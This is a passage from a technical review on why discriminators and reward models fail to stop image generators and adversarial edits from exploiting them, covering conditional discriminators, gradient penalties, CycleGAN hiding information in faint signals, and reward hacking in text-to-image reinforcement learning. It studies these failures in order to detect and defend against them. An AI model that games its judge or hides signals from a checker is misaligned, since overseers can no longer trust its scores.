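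The paper reports no measurements that support this claim. Its experiments consist of example pictures and a speed test, in which the method produced about 201 edits per second and its three competitors between 6 and 85. They don't include tests of the edits on another classifier or of what people see in them. To support the discriminator's role, the paper cites AdvGAN and *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, but both use GANs to fool classifiers. AdvGAN had a 98.3% success rate on digits with a discriminator in place, which is evidence against the claim.

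The pictures look sensible. To turn a 7 into a 4, for example, the generator adds a vertical line at the upper left and removes the top bar. But all the examples are handwritten digits, letters and Chinese characters, where a few strokes distinguish one class from another. Zhao admits that the method did worse on photographs of similar bird species, where classifiers have much more texture to rely on.

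Zhao's discriminator has an extra output that predicts the class, which may have helped. The generator has to satisfy this output as well as the target classifier, so a pattern that affects only the target classifier would not be enough. However, the extra output learns from the same images, so it may pick up some of the same non-robust features. Zhao could have reported how often it agreed with the target classifier, as a rough version of the oracle score.

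### Giving the discriminator the intended class

Suppose a generator has to turn a sneaker into an ankle boot, but only adds a faint texture that changes the classifier's prediction. The image still looks like a real sneaker, so an ordinary discriminator may give it a high score.

Mertes and colleagues address this by giving the discriminator a class label $y$ along with the image. The formula for the best possible discriminator then becomes

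$$D^*(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{data}}(x, y) + p_g(x, y)}$$

where each $p$ now measures how likely the image and the label are to occur together. A sneaker labelled "ankle boot" almost never occurs in the real data, so the best discriminator gives it a score near zero. To get a higher score, the generator has to add something that real boots have, such as a shaft.

The class label helps less with adversarial edits, because the correct label for an altered sneaker is still "sneaker", and a sneaker with faint texture closely resembles real images with that label. Dunn and colleagues use the label to prevent large adversarial edits from turning the object into something else, which it can do, but it does little about texture.

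For real images, Mertes and colleagues use the target classifier's predicted label, even if it is wrong. This suits an explanation, which should show what this particular classifier treats as a boot. In their main experiment, 87.7% of the counterfactual edits changed the classifier's answer. The edited images had an average structural similarity of 0.90 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The published examples add or remove the shaft of a boot, a change that people can name.

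The same design can also produce "alterfactual" edits, which change an image as much as possible without changing the classifier's prediction. On shoes, the prediction stayed the same for 96.2% of edits. On greyscale pictures of people in face masks, it stayed the same for only 48.9%, which is no better than chance with two classes. The team had left out a loss that discourages relevant changes, and had trained the classifier for only one pass over that data. Even so, the result shows that a discriminator with class labels doesn't guarantee that an edit has the intended effect on the classifier.

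The study did not test a version without the label, so it can't show how many artifacts the label prevented. Its user study doesn't answer this either, because people who saw counterfactual edits were not significantly better than a control group at predicting the classifier's answers.

### Merging the discriminator with the classifier

Bischof and colleagues change the classifier itself. Their network returns three probabilities: that an image is real and undamaged, that it is real and damaged, or that it is fake. Its loss is

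$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_0}[\log D(x)_0] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_1}[\log D(x)_1] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}[\log D(G(x))_{\text{fake}}]$$

where $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the undamaged and damaged images and $X$ contains both. The generator tries to move each image to the opposite class without raising the probability of "fake".

If the generator starts adding a faint texture to images of healthy apples so that they are classified as damaged, the network is trained on images that contain the texture and are labelled fake. It can then learn that the texture isn't evidence of damage. This design can therefore reduce artifacts by correcting the classifier error that makes them effective, whereas training an ordinary discriminator doesn't change the target classifier.

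The method produces a new classifier with different weaknesses, and the edits explain only that new classifier. A hospital therefore can't use this method to understand a classifier it already uses.

The team tested several network designs on about 5,800 photographs of apples, half of them with worm damage. Swin is a type of vision transformer, and the hybrid combines a vision transformer with a small convolutional network. The table gives FID for edits from the better of two generators.

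| Design of the merged network | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy when merged | FID of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.2% | 83.6% | 0.043 |
| ResNet50 | 93.7% | 86.6% | 0.114 |
| Swin Small | 97.8% | 95.2% | 0.021 |
| Hybrid | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.016 |

Accuracy dropped significantly for the two ResNets but not for the hybrid, although the paper reports no significant drop. The choice of discriminator also greatly affected FID. Training with the weaker generator collapsed when the discriminator was the Swin or hybrid network, so a more powerful discriminator wasn't always better.

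These FID values compare all the edits with all the photographs, which favours edits that barely alter the apple. The appendix uses a stricter test, comparing edits only with real images of the intended class. On this test, the hybrid's FID rises from 0.016 to between 0.13 and 0.14. Smaller sets tend to give higher FID scores, but the edits probably also look less like their new class than one would infer from the 0.016.

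Better evidence comes from photographs of cracked concrete. The researchers subtracted each edited image from its original to find where the generator had changed it, then compared those regions with hand-drawn maps of the cracks. The generator was trained only on class labels, but the overlap was just 12% lower than for the best models trained on such maps. A generator that relied on texture spread across the whole image would have had much less overlap, though this test would not catch an artifact confined to the crack.

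The merged network resisted projected gradient descent better than an ordinarily trained one, but its "fake" output didn't indicate how strong the attack was. This may be because the three probabilities sum to one, so an attack that pushes one class towards certainty also pushes "fake" towards zero. The "fake" output's correlation with the network's error was at most 0.10, which is very weak, although Bischof and colleagues call the output a dependable measure of uncertainty.

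### A discriminator for a single image

IMAGINE makes variations of one photograph by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a trained classifier gives the photograph's class. This is activation maximisation, so it is prone to the same false textures as DeepDream. To limit them, Wang and colleagues match statistics of the classifier's activations, such as their averages and spread, between the new image and the photograph. They then add a discriminator that compares small patches of the two:

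$$\max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim x^0}[d(p)] - \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \hat{x}}[d(p)]$$

Here $x^0$ is the photograph, $\hat{x}$ is the new image, and $p$ is a patch from either. The optimisation runs without the discriminator for the first 2,000 steps. It then alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the image for another 2,000.

The most useful comparison is with DeepInversion, an earlier method without a discriminator. Wang and colleagues matched its activations to the photograph in the same way, so the discriminator is one of the main remaining differences. People judged the IMAGINE image more realistic in 99% of comparisons for objects and 98% for scenes. FID fell from 65.9 to 38.3 for objects and from 53.7 to 47.3 for scenes. But DeepInversion also pulls each image towards the average activations of the classifier's training data, which may have made its images worse. The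 comparison therefore suggests that the discriminator helps a lot, but doesn't isolate its effect.

DeepInversion scored highest on diversity, measured as perceptual distance from the reference photograph. Wang and colleagues attribute the high score to its artifacts, since strange textures also increase that distance. When people judged diversity instead, they preferred IMAGINE.

The classifier is supposed to give these images the same answer it gives the photograph, so they aren't adversarial edits. But the paper also applies the method to counterfactual edits, by replacing the part of a cardinal that distinguishes it from a summer tanager. A mask protects the rest of the picture, and a real photograph of a tanager supplies the statistics to match. This leaves much less room for artifacts, but the paper shows only two such edits and reports no measurements of them.

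### Limiting how sharply the score can change

A discriminator influences an edit only through the gradient of its score, and several common settings limit how large that gradient can be. R1 adds this penalty to the discriminator's loss:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's raw score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the R1 penalty. The penalty is large when the score changes steeply around real images, so it keeps the score fairly flat there. Without it, a discriminator can keep sharpening the boundary between real and generated images even when the two are almost the same. The generator then receives large gradients that move it away from the data it has nearly matched, and training can oscillate without converging.

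Dunn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use a different gradient penalty, known as WGAN-GP:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\tilde{x}} D(\tilde{x})\| - 1)^2\big]$$

The points $\tilde{x}$ lie at random positions on straight lines between real and generated images. This penalty keeps the slope close to 1 instead of zero, so the generator gets a steady gradient towards the real data.

Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope by dividing each layer's weights by the most that layer can stretch any input. Together, the layers then can't stretch the difference between two images by much, as long as the network's other operations don't stretch it much either.

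For adversarial edits, a limited slope has an advantage and a drawback. If the slope is never more than $L$, then a change $\delta$ to an image can move the score by only so much:

$$|D(x + \delta) - D(x)| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

The slope limit prevents an optimiser from greatly raising the discriminator's score with a faint pattern, but it also prevents the discriminator from greatly lowering its score for one. In the earlier linear example, the shortest edit had a length of 1.79 and moved the classifier's score by 4. With a slope limit of 1, that edit could lower the discriminator's score by at most 1.79. The researcher can compensate by giving the realism term more weight, so they need to choose the slope limit and that weight together.

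The argument applies to any network that obeys the slope limit, but none of the edit studies above compares discriminators with and without one, so how much the limit matters for real edits is unknown. R1 also penalizes only the average slope at the training images, so it doesn't guarantee a limited slope at an unusual edit.

### Changing what the discriminator sees

With few training images, a discriminator can memorise the real ones and reject everything else. Augmentation makes this harder by randomly shifting, rotating or recolouring images before they reach the discriminator. The changes have to apply to both real and generated images, or the generator may learn to produce tilted or discoloured pictures.

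Augmentation may also stop an edit from depending on an exact arrangement of pixels, much as random transformations made adversarial patches more robust. But it can also hide artifacts, because a discriminator trained on many blurred images learns less about fine texture, where many artifacts are. Bischof and colleagues used crops, flips, rotations, slight blurring and small colour changes, partly to make real and generated images more alike, but didn't test the method without these augmentations.

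A discriminator can also judge patches instead of whole images. Small patches work well for detecting false texture, but they can't show that a dog has five legs if each leg looks right on its own. SinGAN, a GAN that learns from a single image, addresses this by judging patches at several resolutions, so the same patch size covers fine detail in one version of the image and large shapes in another. Wang and colleagues found that SinGAN did well on mountains and other repetitive scenes but often broke up animals or merged them into the background. Their own method had the same problem when they stopped matching the classifier's deeper activations, which reflect object shape. The patch discriminator therefore seems to have improved local detail, while the classifier's deeper layers kept the object together.

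Projected GAN, like StyleGAN-XL, builds its discriminators on the activations of pretrained networks. These activations already describe objects and textures, so the discriminators need less training to give useful gradients. This is risky for adversarial edits because, if the pretrained network relies on the same non-robust features as the target classifier, both may respond to a faint texture as they would to a real object. Such a shared weakness might explain the Adversarial Pivotal Tuning edit with no clear visible change, but a single edit isn't enough to prove it.

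### Training the discriminator on adversarial examples

Since a discriminator is a neural network, small perturbations can fool it too. Rob-GAN adds a third player that attacks the discriminator during training. For real images, the discriminator minimises its loss under the worst small perturbation:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} -\log D(x + \delta)\Big]$$

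In Rob-GAN, the inner training step searches for the perturbation that makes a real image seem most fake, and the outer step trains the discriminator to classify the perturbed image as real. This keeps the discriminator's score stable around real images, as the R1 penalty is also meant to do. Rob-GAN was designed to speed up training, improve generated images and make the discriminator's class predictions more robust, not to remove artifacts from edits.

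Rob-GAN trains its discriminator to label a photograph with a small adversarial perturbation as real, while AdvGAN trains its discriminator to label one as fake. A discriminator trained like Rob-GAN's may be harder to manipulate with faint patterns, but because it has learned to ignore them, it could give a high score to a photograph whose only change is adversarial noise. For edits, it would make more sense to perturb the generated images until they seem real to the discriminator, and then train it to reject them.

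## Why can a generator still get past its discriminator?

A discriminator is a classifier with the classes "real" and "generated", so an optimiser can exploit it much as it exploits the target classifier. Studies of generated faces show that detectable artifacts remain even when the discriminator keeps learning, and that a newly trained classifier can find them. The artifacts a classifier finds depend partly on its architecture, so a group of detectors with different architectures should miss fewer artifacts than a single detector. None of these studies tested this on adversarial edits.

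### Blind spots in the discriminator

A discriminator can learn non-robust features just as the target classifier does. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) argues that a generator can exploit these weaknesses, and that once the discriminator learns to recognise one adversarial pattern, the generator will easily find another. A result in *Don't let your discriminator be fooled* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2019) supports this indirectly. Making the discriminator robust to small perturbations lowered one GAN's FID from 34.3 to 24.1.

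An edit can therefore produce the intended output from the target classifier, pass the discriminator, and still be an artifact. It may contain a strange texture that people notice but the discriminator scores as real. Or it may look normal to people but contain a faint pattern that only the target classifier responds to.

The linear example shows how much a blind spot matters. In the earlier version, the discriminator penalised all 10,000 faint textures equally, and a strong enough penalty made the edit almost entirely visible. Suppose instead that it responds to only half of them. The optimiser then minimises

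$$(\Delta v)^2 + (1+\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{5{,}000} (\Delta t_i)^2 + \sum_{i=5{,}001}^{10{,}000} (\Delta t_i)^2$$

while still raising the classifier's score by 4. As before, each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight divided by its cost. For every point that the visible attribute contributes, the penalised textures contribute $5{,}000 \times 0.02^2/(1+\lambda) = 2/(1+\lambda)$. The other textures contribute 2, whatever the penalty. The visible attribute's share of the score change is

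$$\frac{1}{3 + \dfrac{2}{1+\lambda}}$$

which never exceeds one third, however large $\lambda$ becomes.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Attribute's share if the discriminator responds to all textures | Attribute's share if it responds to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 29.4% |
| 39 | 90.9% | 32.8% |
| Limit as $\lambda$ grows | 100% | 33.3% |

At a penalty of 39, textures that the discriminator misses account for about 66% of the score change, while those it penalises account for less than 2%. This leaves the discriminator almost nothing to penalise, so an edit can get a good realism score even though most of it is an artifact.

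If the discriminator misses a fraction $q$ of the textures, the attribute can supply at most $1/(1+4q)$ of the change. If it misses a quarter of them, the attribute can supply at most half. For the attribute to supply 90%, the discriminator could miss no more than about 3% of the textures. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why giving the realism term more weight may not help.

### Discriminators give poor guidance on faint detail

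In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) looked for flaws that real discriminators miss. Instead of training a generator, they adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using the gradient of a discriminator that was learning to tell these images from ten originals. If the discriminator had given perfect guidance, the pixels would have matched the originals.

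The team compared the images by spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness varies across a picture. Fine texture has a high frequency. On artificial images with equally strong coarse and fine patterns, the pixels came to match both at about the same speed. The discriminator gave poor guidance wherever a pattern was weak, whatever its frequency. Fine detail is usually weak in photographs, so most of the mismatch remained there. For the same reason, the discriminator could fail to suppress a faint adversarial texture.

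*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) seems to find the opposite. In its examples, a trained discriminator made the same prediction from an image's high-frequency components alone as from the whole image. Both findings could be right if a discriminator relies heavily on the fine detail that is strong enough for it to detect and misses weaker fine detail.

Schwarz and colleagues then tested StyleGAN2 with a simple detector that uses only the shape of the high-frequency end of an image's spectrum. They also fine-tuned each generator with a second discriminator that operated on the spectrum.

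| Images | Detector accuracy, original | Detector accuracy, with spectral discriminator | FID, original | FID, with spectral discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each accuracy figure is based on about 200 test images, so small differences mean little. Still, a discriminator built to close a known gap only partly closed it, and FID got worse in all three cases.

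### Running DeepDream on a discriminator

The art project *Discriminator Synthesis* gives a rough idea of what a discriminator responds to. Diego Porres fed a photograph of a face to StyleGAN2 discriminators trained on subjects such as faces, cars and churches, then ran DeepDream on a chosen layer, a method he called Discriminator Dreaming. In the models he examined layer by layer, the high-resolution layers generally produced nothing meaningful, while layers at coarser scales gave more interesting pictures. Porres notes that the features a discriminator uses to tell real from fake won't necessarily make sense to people.

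The strange patterns in these pictures don't show that the discriminator would score the pictures as real, because a hidden layer may respond to signs of a fake as well as signs of a photograph. Porres reports no scores, and the project involves no target classifier. A more direct test would be to alter a photograph to raise the discriminator's final score, then ask people whether the new version looked more realistic.

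### Hidden signals in images that look right

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs to learn from. One generator, $F$, turns a photograph into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map into a photograph. A discriminator for each kind of image pushes the results towards realism. A further loss, called cycle consistency, is low when a photograph $x$ survives the round trip:

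$$\|G(F(x)) - x\|$$

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned those maps back into photographs. The reconstructed photographs lost very little detail, even though a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains. In one example, $G$ restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey. $F$ had encoded the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal.

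This signal was fragile. JPEG compression destroyed it, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 of the 256 brightness levels was enough to do nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. Imperceptible changes to a map could also make $G$ produce any chosen aerial photograph.

Chu and colleagues describe the training as a continual adversarial attack, in which $F$ learns to make adversarial examples for $G$. As training continued, $G$ became easier to attack, and smaller changes were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. The target classifier in an ordinary adversarial edit can't become easier to attack in this way, because it stays fixed. But Chu and colleagues also warn about objectives that combine several networks in general, such as the one used in Adversarial Pivotal Tuning.

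CycleGAN's discriminators kept learning throughout and still let the signal through. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that detecting it is too hard because the discriminator never receives a real and a fake version of the same scene. They tested two defences:

- The first adds random noise to the translated image before the second generator reconstructs the original, so that a faint signal no longer survives.
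- The second adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original and its reconstruction in random order and has to tell which is fake.

To estimate how much information was hidden, the team removed faint variations from the translated image by replacing every colour with the nearest one from the real maps' palette, then measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also measured how sensitive the reconstruction was to added noise. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

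| | Video game scenes: hidden information | Video game scenes: noise sensitivity | Aerial photographs: hidden information | Aerial photographs: noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences substantially reduced the hidden information, and the translations became slightly more accurate. But most of the defended versions also gave the cycle-consistency loss less weight, which by itself reduces the pressure to hide information. The cleanest comparison is the noise defence on aerial photographs, where the loss weights stayed the same and hidden information fell from 21.8 to 12.3. Neither defence removed the hidden information completely. With the guess discriminator, for example, the model still encoded some road markings in the translated game scenes.

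The paired design might suit adversarial edits. A discriminator could receive a photograph and its edit in random order and guess which is the edit. If the edit only made a car blue, the discriminator would have little basis for guessing, but an odd texture over the image would reveal the edit. Seeing both images would also make faint changes easier to find. None of the edit methods described so far gives its discriminator both images at once.

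### A new classifier finds what the discriminator missed

Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, tested whether a generator could remove its artifacts if training penalised them directly. They started with Progressive GAN, which generates faces, and trained a classifier to tell its images from photographs. The classifier judges small patches separately and averages the results. The team then froze the classifier and fine-tuned the generator to evade it, while the discriminator kept learning:

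$$\min_G \max_D \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(G, C)\big]$$

The second term is low when the classifier $C$ labels the generated faces as real. This resembles an adversarial edit with a co-trained discriminator, except that the target classifier predicts whether an image is real instead of which object it shows.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%, although the faces looked much the same. Average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks images without using a fixed cut-off, fell less, so the classifier was still responding to some of the remaining artifacts.

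Chai and colleagues next trained a new classifier on the fine-tuned generator's faces, and accuracy recovered. To find out what the new classifier relied on, they took the most informative patch from each image and used another network to label which part of the picture it came from. The new classifier relied less on the background and more on facial features than the first one did. They conclude that artifacts are easiest to hide in plain backgrounds, while those in textured regions such as hair remain detectable.

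The co-trained discriminator had access to the same faces as the new classifier, but its training hadn't removed these artifacts. The experiment doesn't show why. The discriminator may have lacked the capacity to detect them, or it may have detected them without giving the generator a useful gradient.

### Independently trained generators leave similar artifacts

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, repeated this process over five rounds. In the first, they trained several StyleGAN2 generators on the same photographs of faces, each from a different random start. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers, each on images from 15 of the generators, and tested them on generators that they hadn't used for training. In later rounds, they trained new generators from scratch to fool both their own discriminator and a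 frozen classifier from every earlier round:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log D(G(z)) - \phi \sum_j \log C_j(G(z))$$

$C_j$ is the probability that the image is real, according to the classifier from round $j$. A weight $\phi$ of only 0.001 was enough.

| Round | Generated images caught by classifiers from the same round | Generated images caught by classifiers from the previous round | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
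| 1 | 99.3% | – | 36.98 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 2.8% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 1.4% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 1.8% | 36.83 |

New generators almost always fooled the old classifiers, and new classifiers then caught most of the new images. FID barely changed, so it did not reflect the change in artifacts. The new classifiers also worked on generators not used in their training, which means that independently trained generators had moved to similar new artifacts. The decline to 85.8% suggests that the artifacts may become less similar in later rounds.

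A newer classifier couldn't replace an older one, because classifiers from rounds 2 to 5 caught less than 1% of the images from round 1. When Pathak and Dufour trained generators against only the latest classifier, the generators alternated between two sets of artifacts, and a classifier from two rounds earlier could detect the artifacts again.

Fine-tuning a finished generator from round 1 also moved it to the artifacts of round 2. This is closer than training from scratch to what happens in an adversarial edit, where the optimiser usually starts from a trained generator.

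By contrast, in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, a simple GAN learned to fool the classifier in its objective but not other classifiers trained in the same way. When the researchers gave the classifier more weight, image quality collapsed. Perhaps a small generator of simple images can produce fewer alternative artifacts, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Different architectures detect different artifacts

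Pathak and Dufour also compared three classifier architectures. They trained generators against a single classifier, then tested the generated images only on classifier copies that had not been used in that training. The table shows the average share of images that each architecture caught.

| Classifier tested | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
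|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that learned to fool one ResNet-50 almost always fooled the others, but Inception-v3 still caught about half of its images. The paper concludes that different architectures learn largely different artifacts. These artifacts must overlap somewhat, since the other architectures missed many images that they would probably have caught before the generator learned to fool ResNet-50. Results varied widely between copies, with standard deviations of up to 39 percentage points.

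Most of the variation in the MobileNetV2 results came from differences in what each copy of the classifier had learned. The researchers trained ten copies and one generator against each. In a group of six copies, a generator that fooled one usually fooled the rest. But those six caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained against either of two other copies. Training a generator against several copies at once made it better at fooling copies it hadn't been trained against.

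Pathak and Dufour suggest that size explains the difference. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million parameters, compared with 21.8 million for Inception-v3 and 23.5 million for ResNet-50, so each copy may learn only some of the available artifacts. That is plausible, but MobileNetV2 is the only small architecture in the study, and its design differs from the others in more than size.

### What another detector would add

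A new detector, trained on finished edits but not used to train the generator, can reveal artifacts that the discriminator missed. But high accuracy wouldn't prove that the artifacts are adversarial, because the detector may only be detecting that a generator has redrawn the photograph. The comparison images should therefore come from the same method without its fooling loss. The files also need identical processing. In one of Chai and colleagues' tests, a detector's average precision on faces from a generator it hadn't been trained on rose from 47% to 100% when the real and generated images had different file formats.

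A larger detector may be more sensitive, but it isn't necessarily harder to fool. The ResNet-50 results suggest that a generator able to fool one large network will also fool other copies of it, so adding copies wouldn't help much.

Using several different discriminators looks more promising. In the linear example, two discriminators that each miss a random half of the textures would together miss about a quarter, which raises the limit on the visible attribute's share from one third to one half. Adding a third discriminator would raise it to two thirds. If they all miss the same half, the limit stays at one third. Different architectures overlap partly in what they miss, which suggests that real discriminators fall somewhere in between.

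Pathak and Dufour's generator learned to fool several copies of MobileNetV2. They didn't train a generator against several different architectures at once, but it might learn to fool all of those too. At least one detector of a different design should therefore stay out of the training objective and serve only as a test.

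## Does updating the judge during optimisation stop it from being exploited?

Updating the judge, the network that scores the images, makes it harder to exploit but doesn't reliably prevent it from being exploited. In one comparison, a generator trained against a fixed judge had got worse by step 400, while one trained against an updated judge was still improving at step 800. In another, generators trained against an updated judge improved briefly and then collapsed, and the researchers also had to limit what a generator could gain from a high score.

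These experiments fine-tuned text-to-image and video generators to raise the score of a reward model, which usually predicts what people prefer. They are relevant to adversarial edits because both kinds of optimisation can produce images that a network scores too highly. The main difference is that an adversarial edit must also fool a target classifier, which has to stay fixed, so only the discriminator can be updated.

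### Artifacts under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text, on four different rewards:

- HPS predicts which images people would prefer.
- GDino uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are there.
- ORM uses a language model that can process images to judge whether the picture matches the text.
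- The fourth reward combines HPS and GDino.

The generator was trained with reinforcement learning. It produces several images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires only the scores, whereas the attacks on classifiers described earlier mostly follow the gradient of the score with respect to the image.

Training mainly improved the measures most closely related to each reward and often worsened others. HPS led to bright, oversaturated pictures, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Under all four rewards, the generator produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains but did not remove the oversaturation or the artifacts.

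Artifacts therefore don't require gradients through the judge, although Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that methods with access to those gradients may be more prone to reward hacking.

It is less clear how many of the artifacts the training created. Janus-Pro already produced flawed images, and GPT-4o rated the smaller version's images as more realistic after training on any of the four rewards. The larger version's realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS and to 0.52 under GDino, but rose under the other two rewards. Some of the artifacts may be flaws that existed before training and that no reward penalised.

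He, Ye and colleagues (*GARDO*, 2025) show a clearer case. They used Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion-type generators, with a reward based on OCR, software that reads the text in a picture. When asked for a shopfront with a word on it, the generator produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds and visual artifacts. An OCR reward depends only on the text, so the rest of the picture can deteriorate without lowering the score.

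### Adding a judge that detects artifacts

To test whether existing reward models detect artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each pairing a clean image with a flawed one for the same text. Eight reward models ranked the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

The team then built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled images. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and starts by asking whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure collects the images that the model misjudged, uses them to reword the question, and keeps the wordings that best separate clean images from flawed ones. The model's own weights don't change. The reward is the probability it gives to the answer "no", as a share of the total for "yes"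 and "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward ranked 161 of the 202 pairs correctly and tied on two, an accuracy of 80%. The paper doesn't state whether these pairs were separate from the images used to word the question, so accuracy on new images could be lower.

Adding ArtifactReward to the HPS run raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colours. Similarly, realism for the larger version of Janus-Pro rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while aesthetics fell from 0.65 to 0.58. All these ratings come from GPT-4o, which was not used in training but may itself miss some flaws.

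ArtifactReward stays fixed while the generator trains. Since it misranks about a fifth of the pairs, a longer run might produce artifacts that it scores as clean. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a related approach, with separate rewards that penalise known kinds of reward hacking. One checks single images for garbled text that nobody asked for. Others compare the generator's output with that of its original version, to detect changes that would be hard to judge from one image. These rewards only work for failures that somebody has already noticed.

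### How Adv-GRPO retrains the judge

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, keep changing the judge instead. Their method, Adv-GRPO, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a text-to-image generator. In the first version, the judge is PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator produces 16 images for one text, and PickScore gives each a score $R(x^i)$.
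2. The method converts each score into an advantage, $\hat{A}^i = (R(x^i) - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
3. The method compares the average score of the generated images with that of a set of high-quality reference images.
4. If the generated images score higher on average, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the judge as a discriminator. Otherwise the judge stays as it is.

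The retraining uses the ordinary GAN discriminator loss, with the reference images as real examples and the generated ones as fakes. Only the last two layers of PickScore's image network change, which probably helps preserve what it learned about people's preferences.

The check in step 3 can miss an artifact because it compares two averages, while the generator's training depends on score differences between images in the same group. If an artifact raises an image's score above the others in its group, training makes that artifact more common, even if every image in the group scores below the references.

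Mao and colleagues couldn't retrain the OCR reward because it follows fixed rules, so they combined it with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image. Their OCR experiments therefore test an extra reward rather than an updated judge.

In the second version, the judge is a small network, or head, on top of DINO, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed, much like the GAN discriminators built on pretrained features. DINO describes each image with one list of numbers for the whole picture, $\mathbf{f}$, and one for each patch. The head $h$ learns to separate reference images from generated ones with a hinge loss:

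$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}[\max(0,\, 1 - h(\mathbf{f}^r))] + \mathbb{E}_{x_g}[\max(0,\, 1 + h(\mathbf{f}^g))]$$

Here $x_r$ is a reference image and $x_g$ a generated one. A reference image stops contributing to this loss once the head scores it above 1, and a generated image once it scores below −1. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$, has the same form but averages over a random selection of patches. The total weights the whole-image loss by 0.7 and the patch loss by 0.3, and the generator's reward combines the head's scores in the same proportions. This head learns throughout, with ten updates for every generator update.

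### What the human comparisons show

Twelve experts compared pairs of images for quality, which includes the absence of artifacts, and for aesthetics.

| Adv-GRPO judge | Compared with | Criterion | Adv-GRPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| OCR plus CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO with OCR | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| DINO head | Original SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
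| DINO head | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |

(The paper's introduction describes the 70.0% as a result for aesthetics, but the abstract and the results section both give it as quality.)

The two generators reached almost the same PickScore, 22.78 with a retrained judge and 22.82 with a fixed one, up from 21.70 for SD3. Weaker optimisation therefore doesn't explain why retraining gave better images. But the retrained judge had learned from reference images that the fixed one never received, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from updating the judge and how much from those images.

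The comparison with DINO similarity comes closer to separating them. In that comparison, Flow-GRPO's reward was a fixed measure of how similar a generated image's DINO features were to those of a reference image. Both methods used DINO and the reference images, and the experts preferred the images produced with the updated head. But the head also judges patches and learns its own measure, which may explain part of the result. A better control would train the same head once and then freeze it.

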